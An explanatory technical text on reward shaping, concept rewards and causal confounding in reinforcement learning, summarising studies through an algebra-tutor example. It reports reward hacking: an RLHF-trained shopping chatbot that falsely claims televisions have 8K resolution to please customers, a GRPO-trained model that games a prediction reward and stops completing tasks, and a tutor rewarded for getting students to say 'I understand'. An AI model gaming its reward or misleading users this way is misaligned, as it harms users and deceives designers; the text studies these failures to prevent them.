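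Tan and colleagues trace this failure to a small change in the formula. Rewarding increases in progress seems safe, since a robot that stays still gets nothing. But suppose the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ, while the agent still discounts its return. The discounted sum is then

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

An agent that maximises this sum tries to spend as much time as possible in high-progress states. Suppose a robot is holding a peg above a hole at 90% progress. It gains 0.1 by inserting the peg but loses 0.6 by dropping it. Without a separate reward for completing the task, holding still may be the better choice.

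Including γ in the shaping reward penalizes waiting. At γ = 0.99, holding the peg at 90% progress incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per step. If the robot waits forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.9, exactly the potential it had gained.

The comparison with a sparse reward also fits the theory. In ten simulated tasks, the robots' final success rate was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% without it, but they reached 80% of that final rate in 395 attempts with shaping, compared with 560 without it. On eight real-world tasks, final success differed much more (95.2% against 68.0%), but the two systems also used different learning algorithms.

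However, the guarantee protects only the reward the designer treats as the task reward. So that no one has to watch the robot, Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 95%. If the model wrongly gives a failed attempt 96%, the robot receives the completion reward for failing, and the potential does not correct this. They describe an optional check for such errors, which compares progress measured from the start with progress measured back from the goal and largely ignores updates where the two disagree.

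### Potentials learned from misleading records

A designer without a good measure of progress can estimate each state's value from past records and use the estimate as a potential. A hidden confounder can make that estimate misleading. In Li and colleagues' hallway example, a potential based on the incompetent demonstrator's records would not change the best policy, but it would steer the robot towards instability early in training.

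In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim replace the misleading estimate with an upper limit on the true value. Suppose the records include the cases where the demonstrator took action x in state s. They reveal what happened in those cases. In the other cases, the demonstrator may have avoided x for a reason that the records don't contain, so they can't reveal what x would have done. The method assumes the best possible result there:

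V̄(s) = max over x of { P(x|s) [R(s, x) + γ E V̄(s′)] + (1 − P(x|s)) [b + γ max V̄] }

P(x|s) is the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose x, R(s, x) is the average recorded reward in those cases, and b is the highest possible reward. The first expression in square brackets is the usual estimate, and the second is the best case. Juliani and colleagues prove that, if every action occurs in every state, repeating the calculation converges to a single solution that is never below the value of the best policy.

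For example, a human tutor's decision might have no later steps and a highest possible reward of 1. In some state, the tutor gave 80% of the students a hint, and 60% of those students solved the exercise. The tutor gave the other 20% a full explanation, and 30% of those students solved it. The usual estimate for a hint is 0.6, but the upper limit is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. For an explanation, the limit is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86, because the records don't show whether it would have helped the other 80%. The state's potential is the larger limit, 0.86.

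The example also shows that the limit is weak for rare actions. The rarer an action is, the closer its limit comes to the best case, so a state with many rare actions gets a high potential almost regardless of what the records contain. In a robot with continuous movements, every exact action is infinitely rare, so Juliani and colleagues use approximations. They average over the actions the demonstrator tended to take instead of choosing the maximum, and they look for the best state nearby instead of anywhere. The result is no longer a guaranteed upper limit, but because it serves only as a potential, an error slows learning without changing the best policy.

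They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, using records from agents and people with a fuller view than the new agent. By hiding different measurements from the new agent, such as the angle of a joint, they created 18 settings. The table compares the best scores within a fixed amount of training, where 1.00 is the score of the same learning algorithm without shaping:

| Method | Mean | Median |
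|---|---|---|
| Potential from the causal upper limit | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Potential from ordinary value estimates (CQL) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Potential from a reward learned from demonstrations (T-REX) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No shaping, but with memory of earlier observations | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The second row is good evidence that the theorem offers limited protection in practice. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. When the researchers hid its forward speed, the agent scored 3,321 without shaping, but only 1,038 after a million steps with ordinary value estimates as a potential. The shaping didn't change which policy was best, but the agent trained with it remained far from that policy.

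The evidence for the causal method is weaker than its mean suggests. Over half of the gain comes from a single Hopper setting, in which the score rose from 372 to 1,442 but varied enormously between runs. Without that setting, the mean would be 1.14. The method raised the score from 1,450 to 2,762 when the researchers hid the angle of Hopper's thigh joint. But it made no difference when they hid all the joint and torso angles, and it lowered the score from 3,750 to 2,963 in one setting with a four-legged robot. Memory was far more effective in several settings, probably because the agent could infer the hidden measurement from earlier observations, but it failed badly in others.

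### When the training algorithm amplifies the shaping reward

The effect of a potential also depends on how the learning algorithm turns rewards into updates. Many algorithms first calculate an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. Juliani and colleagues avoided the widely used PPO algorithm because it usually calculates advantages over many steps, so the shaping rewards in between cancel and have no effect on learning. They may not fully cancel in practice, because Tan and colleagues used PPO in some of the simulated tasks where shaping saved time. With other algorithms, a tiny shaping reward can dominate training.

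Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated this with language models that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model got 10 points for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction Φₜ between 0 and 1, and the model received a shaping reward of

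0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

These rewards add up to at most 0.1 per episode, or 1% of the reward for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem doesn't apply because Φₜ depends on the model's predictions as well as the state.

Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. The model attempts the same task several times. For each attempt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

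advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose that two of four attempts succeed, with rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0. The advantages are about +0.87 for the successes and −0.87 for the failures. Now suppose that all four attempts fail and their shaping rewards total 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. The task reward is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Dividing the remaining shaping rewards by their tiny standard deviation produces advantages of about 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. A difference of 0.02 in shaping reward therefore has a larger effect on training than a success worth 10 had in the first case.

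Reducing the weight of the shaping reward doesn't help. As long as the shaping reward accounts for most of the variation within the group, making its weight ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. The model also lost 0.1 points for invalid actions, and that penalty could account for most of the variation instead. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less.

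In Wang's system, GRPO also treated each step as a separate example with its own reward, and compared up to 200 steps from the four attempts. It therefore never used the sum over the episode, where the shaping rewards cancel. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

The failure then reinforced itself, because training pushed the model towards situations it could easily predict, where it completed fewer tasks. More groups consisted entirely of failures, so the prediction reward dominated more of the updates. In the end, the model predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps and never completed a task. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

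Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both this reward and the unmodified division, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Larger models collapsed too. In ALFWorld, the success rate reached zero after 30 training steps for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 85 for the 4-billion model and 65 for the 8-billion model. The two larger models had first improved to 34% and 41%, so a designer who checked only the early results might have thought the reward was useful.

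Wang then changed one part of the system at a time, using the model with 4 billion parameters. The figures are average success rates over the last six checks during training:

| Version of the training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
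| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward and task reward normalised separately | 31.2% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that the division was a necessary part of the cause. But the model still did no better with the prediction reward than without it. Repairs also had to come early. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after one model had collapsed, that model's success rate stayed at zero in all eleven later checks.

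The last row shows the effect of a remedy from *GDPO* (2026), which describes another problem with normalising several rewards together. If two attempts have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the totals were 0 and 2, so a small improvement counts as much as a large one. In one of that paper's experiments, the reward for correct answers began to decline after about 400 steps. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them. In Wang's experiment this prevented the collapse, but the model still did worse than without the prediction reward.

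Wang also replaced the prediction reward with equally variable random numbers that the model couldn't influence. The success rate fell to 23.4%, but training did not collapse. A concept that the model can easily influence is therefore probably riskier than a noisy one. If the tutoring designers trained with GRPO and all four students in a group failed the test, whether each student said "I understand" could account for most of the differences in reward, and the program can easily get students to say it.

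These results come from a single researcher's preprint and centre on one kind of prediction reward, so they don't show how often concept rewards would collapse in the same way. The amplification follows from the formula, though, and would also affect a proper potential if GRPO normalised its step-by-step rewards.

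## Checking concepts against delayed outcomes

Potential-based shaping limits the harm a spurious concept can do, but it doesn't identify which concepts are spurious. To find out, designers can compare each concept with the delayed result they care about. For the algebra tutor, that result is the test several weeks after the lessons. The comparison is easy to get wrong, because results from the wrong students will keep confirming that "I understand" predicts success, however long the designers wait.

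### The procedure

A sound check has five steps:

1. Each time the program receives a concept reward, the designers record the concept score, its weight, the versions of the policy and the detector, and what they knew about the student beforehand.
2. They wait for the test and add every student's result, noting who never took it.
3. They estimate the link between the concept and the result separately for each version of the policy.
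4. Where they can, they vary the concept at random, so that differences between students can't explain the link.
5. They refit the weight to these estimates, or drop the concept if little of the link remains.

Suppose the program is already teaching when another 1,000 test results arrive from the human tutors' students. As before, 75% of those who said "I understand" passed, compared with 35% of the others. Although the designers used the right outcome and waited long enough, the new results only make a misleading estimate more precise because they come from teaching under the human tutors' policy.

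Among the program's own students, the statement no longer predicts who will pass. The designers would miss this if they added these students' records to the old ones, because the combined data would still show a clear gap.

Collecting data from the new policy means hundreds of students have to sit through bad lessons first. Adjusting for prior knowledge avoids this but requires a good measure of it. If a quick pretest puts 20% of students in the wrong group, the gap within each group is still 33 points, compared with 40 without adjustment.

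Randomisation doesn't depend on such a measure. The human tutors could teach as usual and toss a coin for each student to decide whether to add the question "That makes sense, doesn't it?" The question raises the share of students who say "I understand" from 50% to 95%, but 55% pass with or without it. Dividing the change in the pass rate by the change in that share gives the concept's weight, 0/0.45 = 0.

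If the designers instead randomise students between the human tutors and the program, the pass rate falls by 0.10 and the concept again rises by 0.45, so the same division gives about −0.22. They shouldn't use this as the weight, because the pass rate fell due to the missing exercises, not because students said they understood. With a weight of −0.22, the program would learn to discourage students from saying that they understand. The designers can learn from comparing whole policies that the program does harm, but they need the coin toss to see that the concept deserves no reward.

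Either experiment needs a fair number of students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 390

students. Halving the difference to 5 points would require about four times as many. With 390 per group, the coin toss would measure the weight to within about 0.16 in either direction. That is enough to reject 0.4, but not to distinguish 0 from 0.1.

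### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome such as survival. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, explains that surrogates are attractive because trials based on survival may take too long and need too many patients.

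Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using the word "surrogate". A test for an effect of the treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, this essentially means that the surrogate captures the whole relationship between treatment and outcome:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Here Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Once researchers know the surrogate, knowing the treatment shouldn't improve their prediction of the outcome. If the policy is the treatment, "I understand" fails as a surrogate, because 75% of the students who say it pass under the human tutors and 45% pass under the program.

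Checking this condition requires measuring outcomes under both treatments, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's practical criteria are hard to verify and match his definition only when the endpoints are binary, as they are in the tutoring example. A surrogate that meets the condition for one treatment may also fail it for another that works differently, and with a concept reward, each new version of the policy is a new treatment.

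#### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The tutoring program is an example.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The trial randomised only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by a drug in a preliminary phase. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

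The drugs had the effect doctors chose them for, but they could probably also provoke fatal arrhythmias. This second path from treatment to outcome bypassed the surrogate, just as the program's missing exercises affect the test without passing through the statement. Records of untreated patients could not have revealed this danger, because the drugs caused it.

#### Combining several early measurements

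A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several. They use older data, in which the long-term outcome is known, to predict it from a set of early measurements S and background characteristics X:

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate this index for everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups without waiting for the outcome. For a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years fairly accurately.

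The method relies on three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment independently of anything else that affects the outcome, given X. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early measurements, much as in Prentice's condition. And the relationship between the measurements and the outcome must be the same in the older data as in the experiment.

If "I understand" were the only measurement, the index would be 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.73 for the tutoring program and 0.55 for the human tutors. It would predict an 18-point rise in the pass rate, which actually falls by 10 points. Adding the number of completed exercises could correct this, but only if some students in the old records had skipped exercises, because otherwise the designers could not estimate the effect of skipping.

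Using the index as a reward is riskier than using it to judge a finished programme. An agent trained on the index is rewarded for finding ways to raise it that don't improve the outcome, and each of these violates the second or third assumption.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Developers of language models often train them on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person usually gives the rating straight after the conversation, before acting on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic. They distinguish two ways of estimating the usefulness U of a conversation:

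- **Foresight** averages U over the outcomes that the person expects. Those expectations depend on what the model has just told them.
- **Hindsight** averages U over outcomes from a separate simulation, which doesn't have access to the conversation.

The main test used a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had access to a table with the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. The utility of a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

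A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. It made some judgements right after the customer's decision. For others, it was first told, for example, whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. Each type of chatbot trained on 10,000 such comparisons. With immediate judgements, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions did.

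Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, talked to one of the two chatbots, made a decision and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
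| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

From the first row, the developers would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The immediate rating correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot trained with hindsight. The same question to the same kind of customer was therefore informative under only one of the two policies, so the procedure for the tutor estimates the link separately for each version.

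The experiment is convincing about false claims, but it made hindsight unusually easy. The researchers gave participants their requirements, participants didn't spend their own money, and the "outcome" was a fact already in the chatbot's table. It is harder to simulate an outcome like whether a television still works after three years.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in people's expectations, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation by what it says. That removes one incentive to mislead, but the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys. If the simulation overrates a brand, the chatbot can increase its reward by steering customers towards it. Simulated outcomes therefore need to be compared with real ones occasionally.

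### Conversations that sound successful

A program can sometimes check the result of a conversation directly. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 180 everyday situations in which two people have to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo to help with a client pitch. Leo doesn't know whether she can attend. She wants him to review a slide if she can and present in her place if she can't.

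Each situation comes in two versions that differ in a single private fact, and no plan is correct in both. For example, "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds supportive in both versions but is right in only one. After the conversation, both participants separately record the plan. A program checks that the two records match and satisfy everyone's private conditions, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the recorded plan. A conversation counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

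Kang and colleagues tested thirteen language models and had another model rate how well each conversation achieved its goal. Thirty-six percent of the conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 failed the checks. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), but succeeded on 52% of tasks, compared with 82.5%. Rewarding conversations that appear to achieve their goal would therefore favour the less successful model.

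The method also uses the checks as a reward. Because the result arrives only at the end, the method prompts the model after each turn for the plan it would record if the conversation stopped there, then checks that plan in both worlds. A turn gets credit when the plan starts to fit its own world, and extra credit if the plan from the other world would not fit. The credit is potential-based, so it changes the timing of the model's reward but not the total.

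This method raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.4% to 28.3%. With the same final reward and the same number of conversations, two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reached 25.0% and 26.3%. The new method succeeded on only five more of the 240 test tasks than GRPO, which could easily be chance. Training on verified outcomes probably helped, but the evidence that the paired worlds added anything is weak.

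The second check is also less certain than the first. In a small study, human judgements agreed with the program in every case but with the language model in only 82% of cases. A model that trains on these outcomes could learn to exploit the language model's mistakes.

### Tracing a late reward back to its causes

Even with a trustworthy outcome, designers still have to work out which earlier events deserve the credit. *Return decomposition* replaces one late reward with a learned reward at each step, chosen so that the learned rewards add up to the observed return. In 2023, Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, gave this method a causal form called Generative Return Decomposition (GRD). It learns step rewards r̂ₜ by minimising the average of

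(R − Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r̂ₜ)²

over recorded episodes, where R is the return. It also learns which parts of the state and the action affect the reward, and which affect later states. The policy then receives only the parts of the state that affect the reward, directly or through later states.

GRD learned faster and scored higher than three other methods on all eight simulated robots used in the tests. Each robot got a single reward at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, for example, GRD reached about 15,000 points, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative. The state of a four-legged robot called Ant includes many unused numbers, and adding random noise to them lowered the other methods' scores but not GRD's.

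GRD has a setting that controls how readily it discards parts of the state when it predicts the reward. In Swimmer, the average score was 262 with a moderate setting, 159 with the setting off, and 158 with a setting ten times the moderate one. The scores varied a lot over the five runs, but they suggest that discarding a real cause can lower the score as much as keeping irrelevant inputs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method can in principle recover the true step rewards and causal diagram. The proof assumes that the data contain every common cause and that the reward function never changes. The human tutors' records violate the first assumption if they don't include prior knowledge. A base reward of 0.35 plus 0.4 for each student who says "I understand" would then fit the pass rates perfectly, so return decomposition would produce the spurious weight again. GRD could correct the weight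 later, because it keeps learning from the agent's own episodes.

#### Twelve decisions and one weekly survey

Another option is to have experts draw the causal diagram. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for a nine-month trial with heart patients, planned to start in autumn 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, a program will decide whether to suggest physical activity. It aims to improve how participants feel about physical activity, which a weekly survey will measure. Twelve decisions therefore share one outcome, and some participants won't fill in the survey.

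The diagram contains *mediators*, variables that lie on the path from an action to the outcome. On the beneficial path, a suggestion affects how people expect to feel about activity and how many steps they take in the next four hours, and these affect the weekly result. On the harmful path, too many suggestions make people use the app less, stop wearing the wristband or skip surveys. The app then seems less useful, which affects their feelings about activity a week after that.

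The program learns to divide the weekly reward among the twelve decisions according to the mediators that followed each one. Steps and app use thus serve as concepts, but the weekly survey determines how much credit they receive. The program also estimates how useful people find the app and uses that estimate as a potential function.

To choose between designs, Liu, Cho and colleagues built a simulator from the data of 28 people in an earlier trial and used it to run 200 trials of 75 simulated participants each. Neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor the version that added only the potential did better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Only the version that combined the potential with the division of the weekly reward beat random sending. The gain was small when suggestions had a weak or moderate effect and clear when they had a strong one.

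These results provide little evidence about whether the experts' diagram is correct, because the simulator uses the same two paths. If suggestions also affected people in a way that the experts overlooked, the simulation would not include it. The results do suggest that having the right outcome is not enough when so many decisions share it.

### Can outcomes alone reveal the right causal model?

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, claim that reward based only on outcomes can't distinguish a correct causal model from a wrong one. They prove this for a small diagram:

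X ← C → Y

In the tutoring example, X is the statement "I understand", Y the test result and C prior knowledge. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The learner observes X and Y but not C.
- X has no direct effect on Y.
- The reward depends only on X and Y.
- The learner's possible models include one in which X causes Y.
- Any independence in the data comes from the structure of the diagram and not from effects that happen to cancel (*faithfulness*).

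Under these assumptions, a direct effect explains the correlation between X and Y as well as a hidden common cause does, and the reward gives the learner no reason to reject the direct effect. According to the second part of the theorem, the learner will reject it if it also records what happens in enough episodes where it sets X itself, independently of C. It may still learn only that something like C must exist, not what C is.

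The theorem is correct about passive records, but "outcome reward alone" is a misleading name for the limitation. In the proof, the outcome-only learner sees X and Y as they normally occur, while the other learner can intervene. If the outcome-only learner could also set X at random and knew that it had done so, it would see that Y didn't change. The tutoring designers' coin toss works this way, and it needs only the test as an outcome. The important difference between the learners is therefore whether they have data from interventions.

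Chang and Geng also ran a simulation that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. After 500 episodes, the outcome-only learner assigned a probability of 0.99 to the false direct effect, while the learner with interventions had reduced it to 0.01 within about 50 episodes. They did not train a language model in this way. Their language-model experiments instead tested whether written criticism of a model's causal reasoning improved its answers.

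Designers can also make some decisions without the correct causal model. If they randomise students between the human tutors and the program, the pass rates show which policy is better for those students. They need the causal model to predict how well an untried policy would do, and each round of training on a concept reward produces an untried policy.

### Delay, cost and imperfect outcomes

Suppose the test comes six weeks after the lessons and the designers update the program every week. The latest results then come from a policy six versions old. If the program goes from prompting nobody to prompting everyone in those six weeks, the newest results will still show a 40-point gap when the real gap is already zero. The designers could update less often, or keep some students on a fixed version until their results arrive.

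The experiment also takes about 14 weeks. Enrolling two groups of 390 takes about eight weeks at 100 new students a week, and the last results arrive six weeks later. Designers can test several concepts on the same students by tossing a separate coin for each concept, but each added test raises the chance of a false positive. If they test ten concepts that have no effect, each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter.

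Missing results can reverse a conclusion. Of 1,000 students taught by the program, 450 would pass and 550 would fail. If 200 of those who would fail become discouraged and skip the test, the pass rate among those who take it is 450/800, or 56%, slightly above the human tutors' 55%. Designers should count everyone who started, for example by treating a missing test as a failure.

Finally, the delayed outcome may itself be a proxy. CAST counted deaths, which leaves little room for doubt, but a student can pass a test without knowing algebra. If the program learned to drill only the questions that usually come up, the pass rate would rise, and even a perfectly randomised experiment would support a reward for "the student practises a likely test question". To notice the problem, the designers would need another outcome that never influences the reward, such as the students' results in the following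 year's course, and they would have to wait another year for it.

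## Removing concepts to test what they contribute

The coin toss in the tutoring example varied what students said. Designers can also take the concept out of the reward, the input or a model's activations and measure what changes. Researchers call all of these ablations, but they test different things:

| Test | What the designers do | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Drop the concept from the reward and train a new agent | Whether rewarding the concept improves the true outcome |
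| Re-scoring | Set the concept's score to zero and recalculate the reward for existing records | Whether the reward depends on the concept |
| Editing | Change an input so that only the concept differs | Whether the reward responds to the concept |
| Steering | Erase or add the concept's direction (the change in activations that goes along with it) | Whether the model uses the concept |

Re-scoring, editing and steering would reveal no problem with the algebra tutor's reward. Setting the score for "I understand" to zero lowers the average reward in the human tutors' records from 0.75 to 0.55. Replacing "I understand" with "okay" in a transcript lowers its reward by 0.4, provided the detector works. If the detector is a neural network, erasing the concept's direction will probably stop it from firing. These results confirm that the reward responds to the statement, as the designers intended,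 but they would be the same if the statement did cause students to pass.

Retraining without the concept can expose the problem. If a new program trains on test results alone and learns to teach like the human tutors, 55% of its students pass instead of 45%. Of the four tests, only this one checks for causal mismatch itself, and only if the designers compare true outcomes after behaviour or circumstances have changed. If they stopped both training runs before either program had tried prompting students, about 55% would pass in both cases and the concept would look harmless. Even if retraining exposed the problem, the designers would still need the coin toss to learn whether the statement itself affects the test result.

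### Retraining without a concept

In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to complete tasks by calling software tools. The reward had five components, and the researchers retrained the model with each one set to zero in turn. Removing the component for tool names lowered the score on BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of tool use over several turns, by 6.0 points. Removing the component for the arguments passed to the tools lowered the score on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, by 4.2 points, but raised the score on BFCL Multi-Turn. The researchers attribute this rise to the model calling tools aggressively again once bad arguments no longer lowered its reward. Whether a component helps can therefore depend on the outcome the designers choose.

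The effect of removing a concept can also depend on which attempts receive its reward. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes agents that operate apps through the screen and get extra reward for reaching milestones. Removing this reward from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change, because those attempts then earned nothing. But adding it to successful attempts also lowered performance. If a designer rewarded milestones in every attempt and then removed the reward completely, the harm from the first effect and the benefit from the second would partly cancel.

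The return during training is the wrong measure for such comparisons, because removing a concept changes how the return is calculated. The tutoring program that prompts every student has an average reward of 0.83. When the designers drop the concept and retrain, the average reward falls to 0.55, even though the pass rate rises from 45% to 55%.

Even if the true outcome falls when a concept is removed, that doesn't prove the concept causes success. Verma, who trained the bug-fixing model described earlier, gives an example from another project in *What Broke & Why* (2026). The main reward was an F1 score, which usually measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer. When Verma removed all the auxiliary rewards, the model began to call its tools excessively, and Verma stopped the run after about 600 steps. When Verma instead added the auxiliary rewards to the F1 score whether or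 not the answer was correct, training didn't break down, but the results were worse than with the full method.

The auxiliary rewards may have helped mainly by keeping training stable, and a reward for something else might have done the same. To check this, designers could replace the concept score with a signal that varies about as much but is unrelated to the concept, much as Wang did with random numbers. If the agent does equally well with the substitute, designers have no evidence that the concept itself matters.

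### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues used removal both to find a spurious concept and to correct it. Their Pong agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They found this because their system, Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), lets people read how the agent makes each decision.

A SCoBot first receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree. A person can follow the path through the tree to see which comparisons led to each action.

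In Pong, the unexpected comparison between the two paddles led Delfosse and colleagues to study how the opponent moves. In 100,000 frames of random play, the height of the opponent's paddle correlated almost perfectly with the ball's height. The ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle the more reliable guide.

When the researchers made the opponent invisible, ordinary Pong agents could no longer return the ball. A more common form of inspection, *importance maps*, had not revealed this problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a neural network. For these agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that aims the ball past its opponent.

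To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and 21:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Pong with an invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees the screen | 16.4 | Falls to the level of random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | Falls to the level of random play |
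| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

Random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong, so the score fell almost as far as it could. The retrained agent won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

In ordinary Pong, the scores of the two SCoBots differ by much less than the variation between runs, so testing only there would have suggested that removing the opponent concept made no difference. Making the opponent invisible revealed the problem because the agent could no longer use the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball. Designers who drop a concept from a reward therefore need to compare the agents in conditions where the concept does not predict the outcome.

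Delfosse and colleagues also corrected the problem with a concept reward. When they rewarded an agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it learned to play without relying on the opponent. The reward also made early successes more frequent, with a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with 2,230 for an agent playing at random.

### Changing only the concept

Making the opponent invisible changes the input to a screen the agents had never seen, which could have confused them even if they had been following the ball. Delfosse and colleagues also built a version in which the opponent's paddle stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This breaks the correlation between the paddle and the ball while keeping the picture familiar.

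Text raises the same difficulty. If the designers delete "I understand" from a transcript and the tutor's next line is "Great, I'm glad", a reward model may give the conversation a low score because it no longer makes sense. Replacing the deleted line with a neutral reply such as "okay" is better. Making a similar edit that leaves the concept alone, such as replacing "hello" with "hi", also helps show how much editing by itself affects the score.

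Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to recombine things that already occur. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this to robots that follow verbal instructions. Suppose that in training, instruction A always came with visual cue A, and instruction B with cue B. The test swaps the cues. Its *shortcut rate* is the share of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. This distinguishes a robot that follows the wrong signal from one that fails for another reason.

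The corresponding cases for the tutoring reward are students who know the material but don't say so, and students who say "I understand" but don't know the material. The human tutors' records include both groups. A reward model that relies on that statement will score the second group higher.

Designers can also check the test on a model whose weaknesses they already know. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with an artificial shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. As the rate rose, the classifiers relied more on the shortcut and less on real content. The study measured the importance of real concepts by hiding them from the classifier, and this measure tracked the change in reliance with a correlation of 0.85 on pictures of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. Designers of a concept reward could similarly build one that depends on a known phrase, then see whether their test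 detects that dependence.

### Adding a concept inside a reward model

A reward model usually ends with a simple calculation. If h is the final list of activations for a response, the reward is

r = w · h + b

where w is a learned list of weights and b a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that uses w to study such models. To find a concept's direction v, the library compares the activations for pairs of texts that differ in the concept. It then adds αv to the activations, with α between −2 and 2, and records how the reward changes. This gives a dose-response curve like those that pharmacologists draw for drugs.

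The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a publicly available reward model. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between v and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The slope is the change in reward per unit of α:

| Concept | Alignment | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 |
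| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 |

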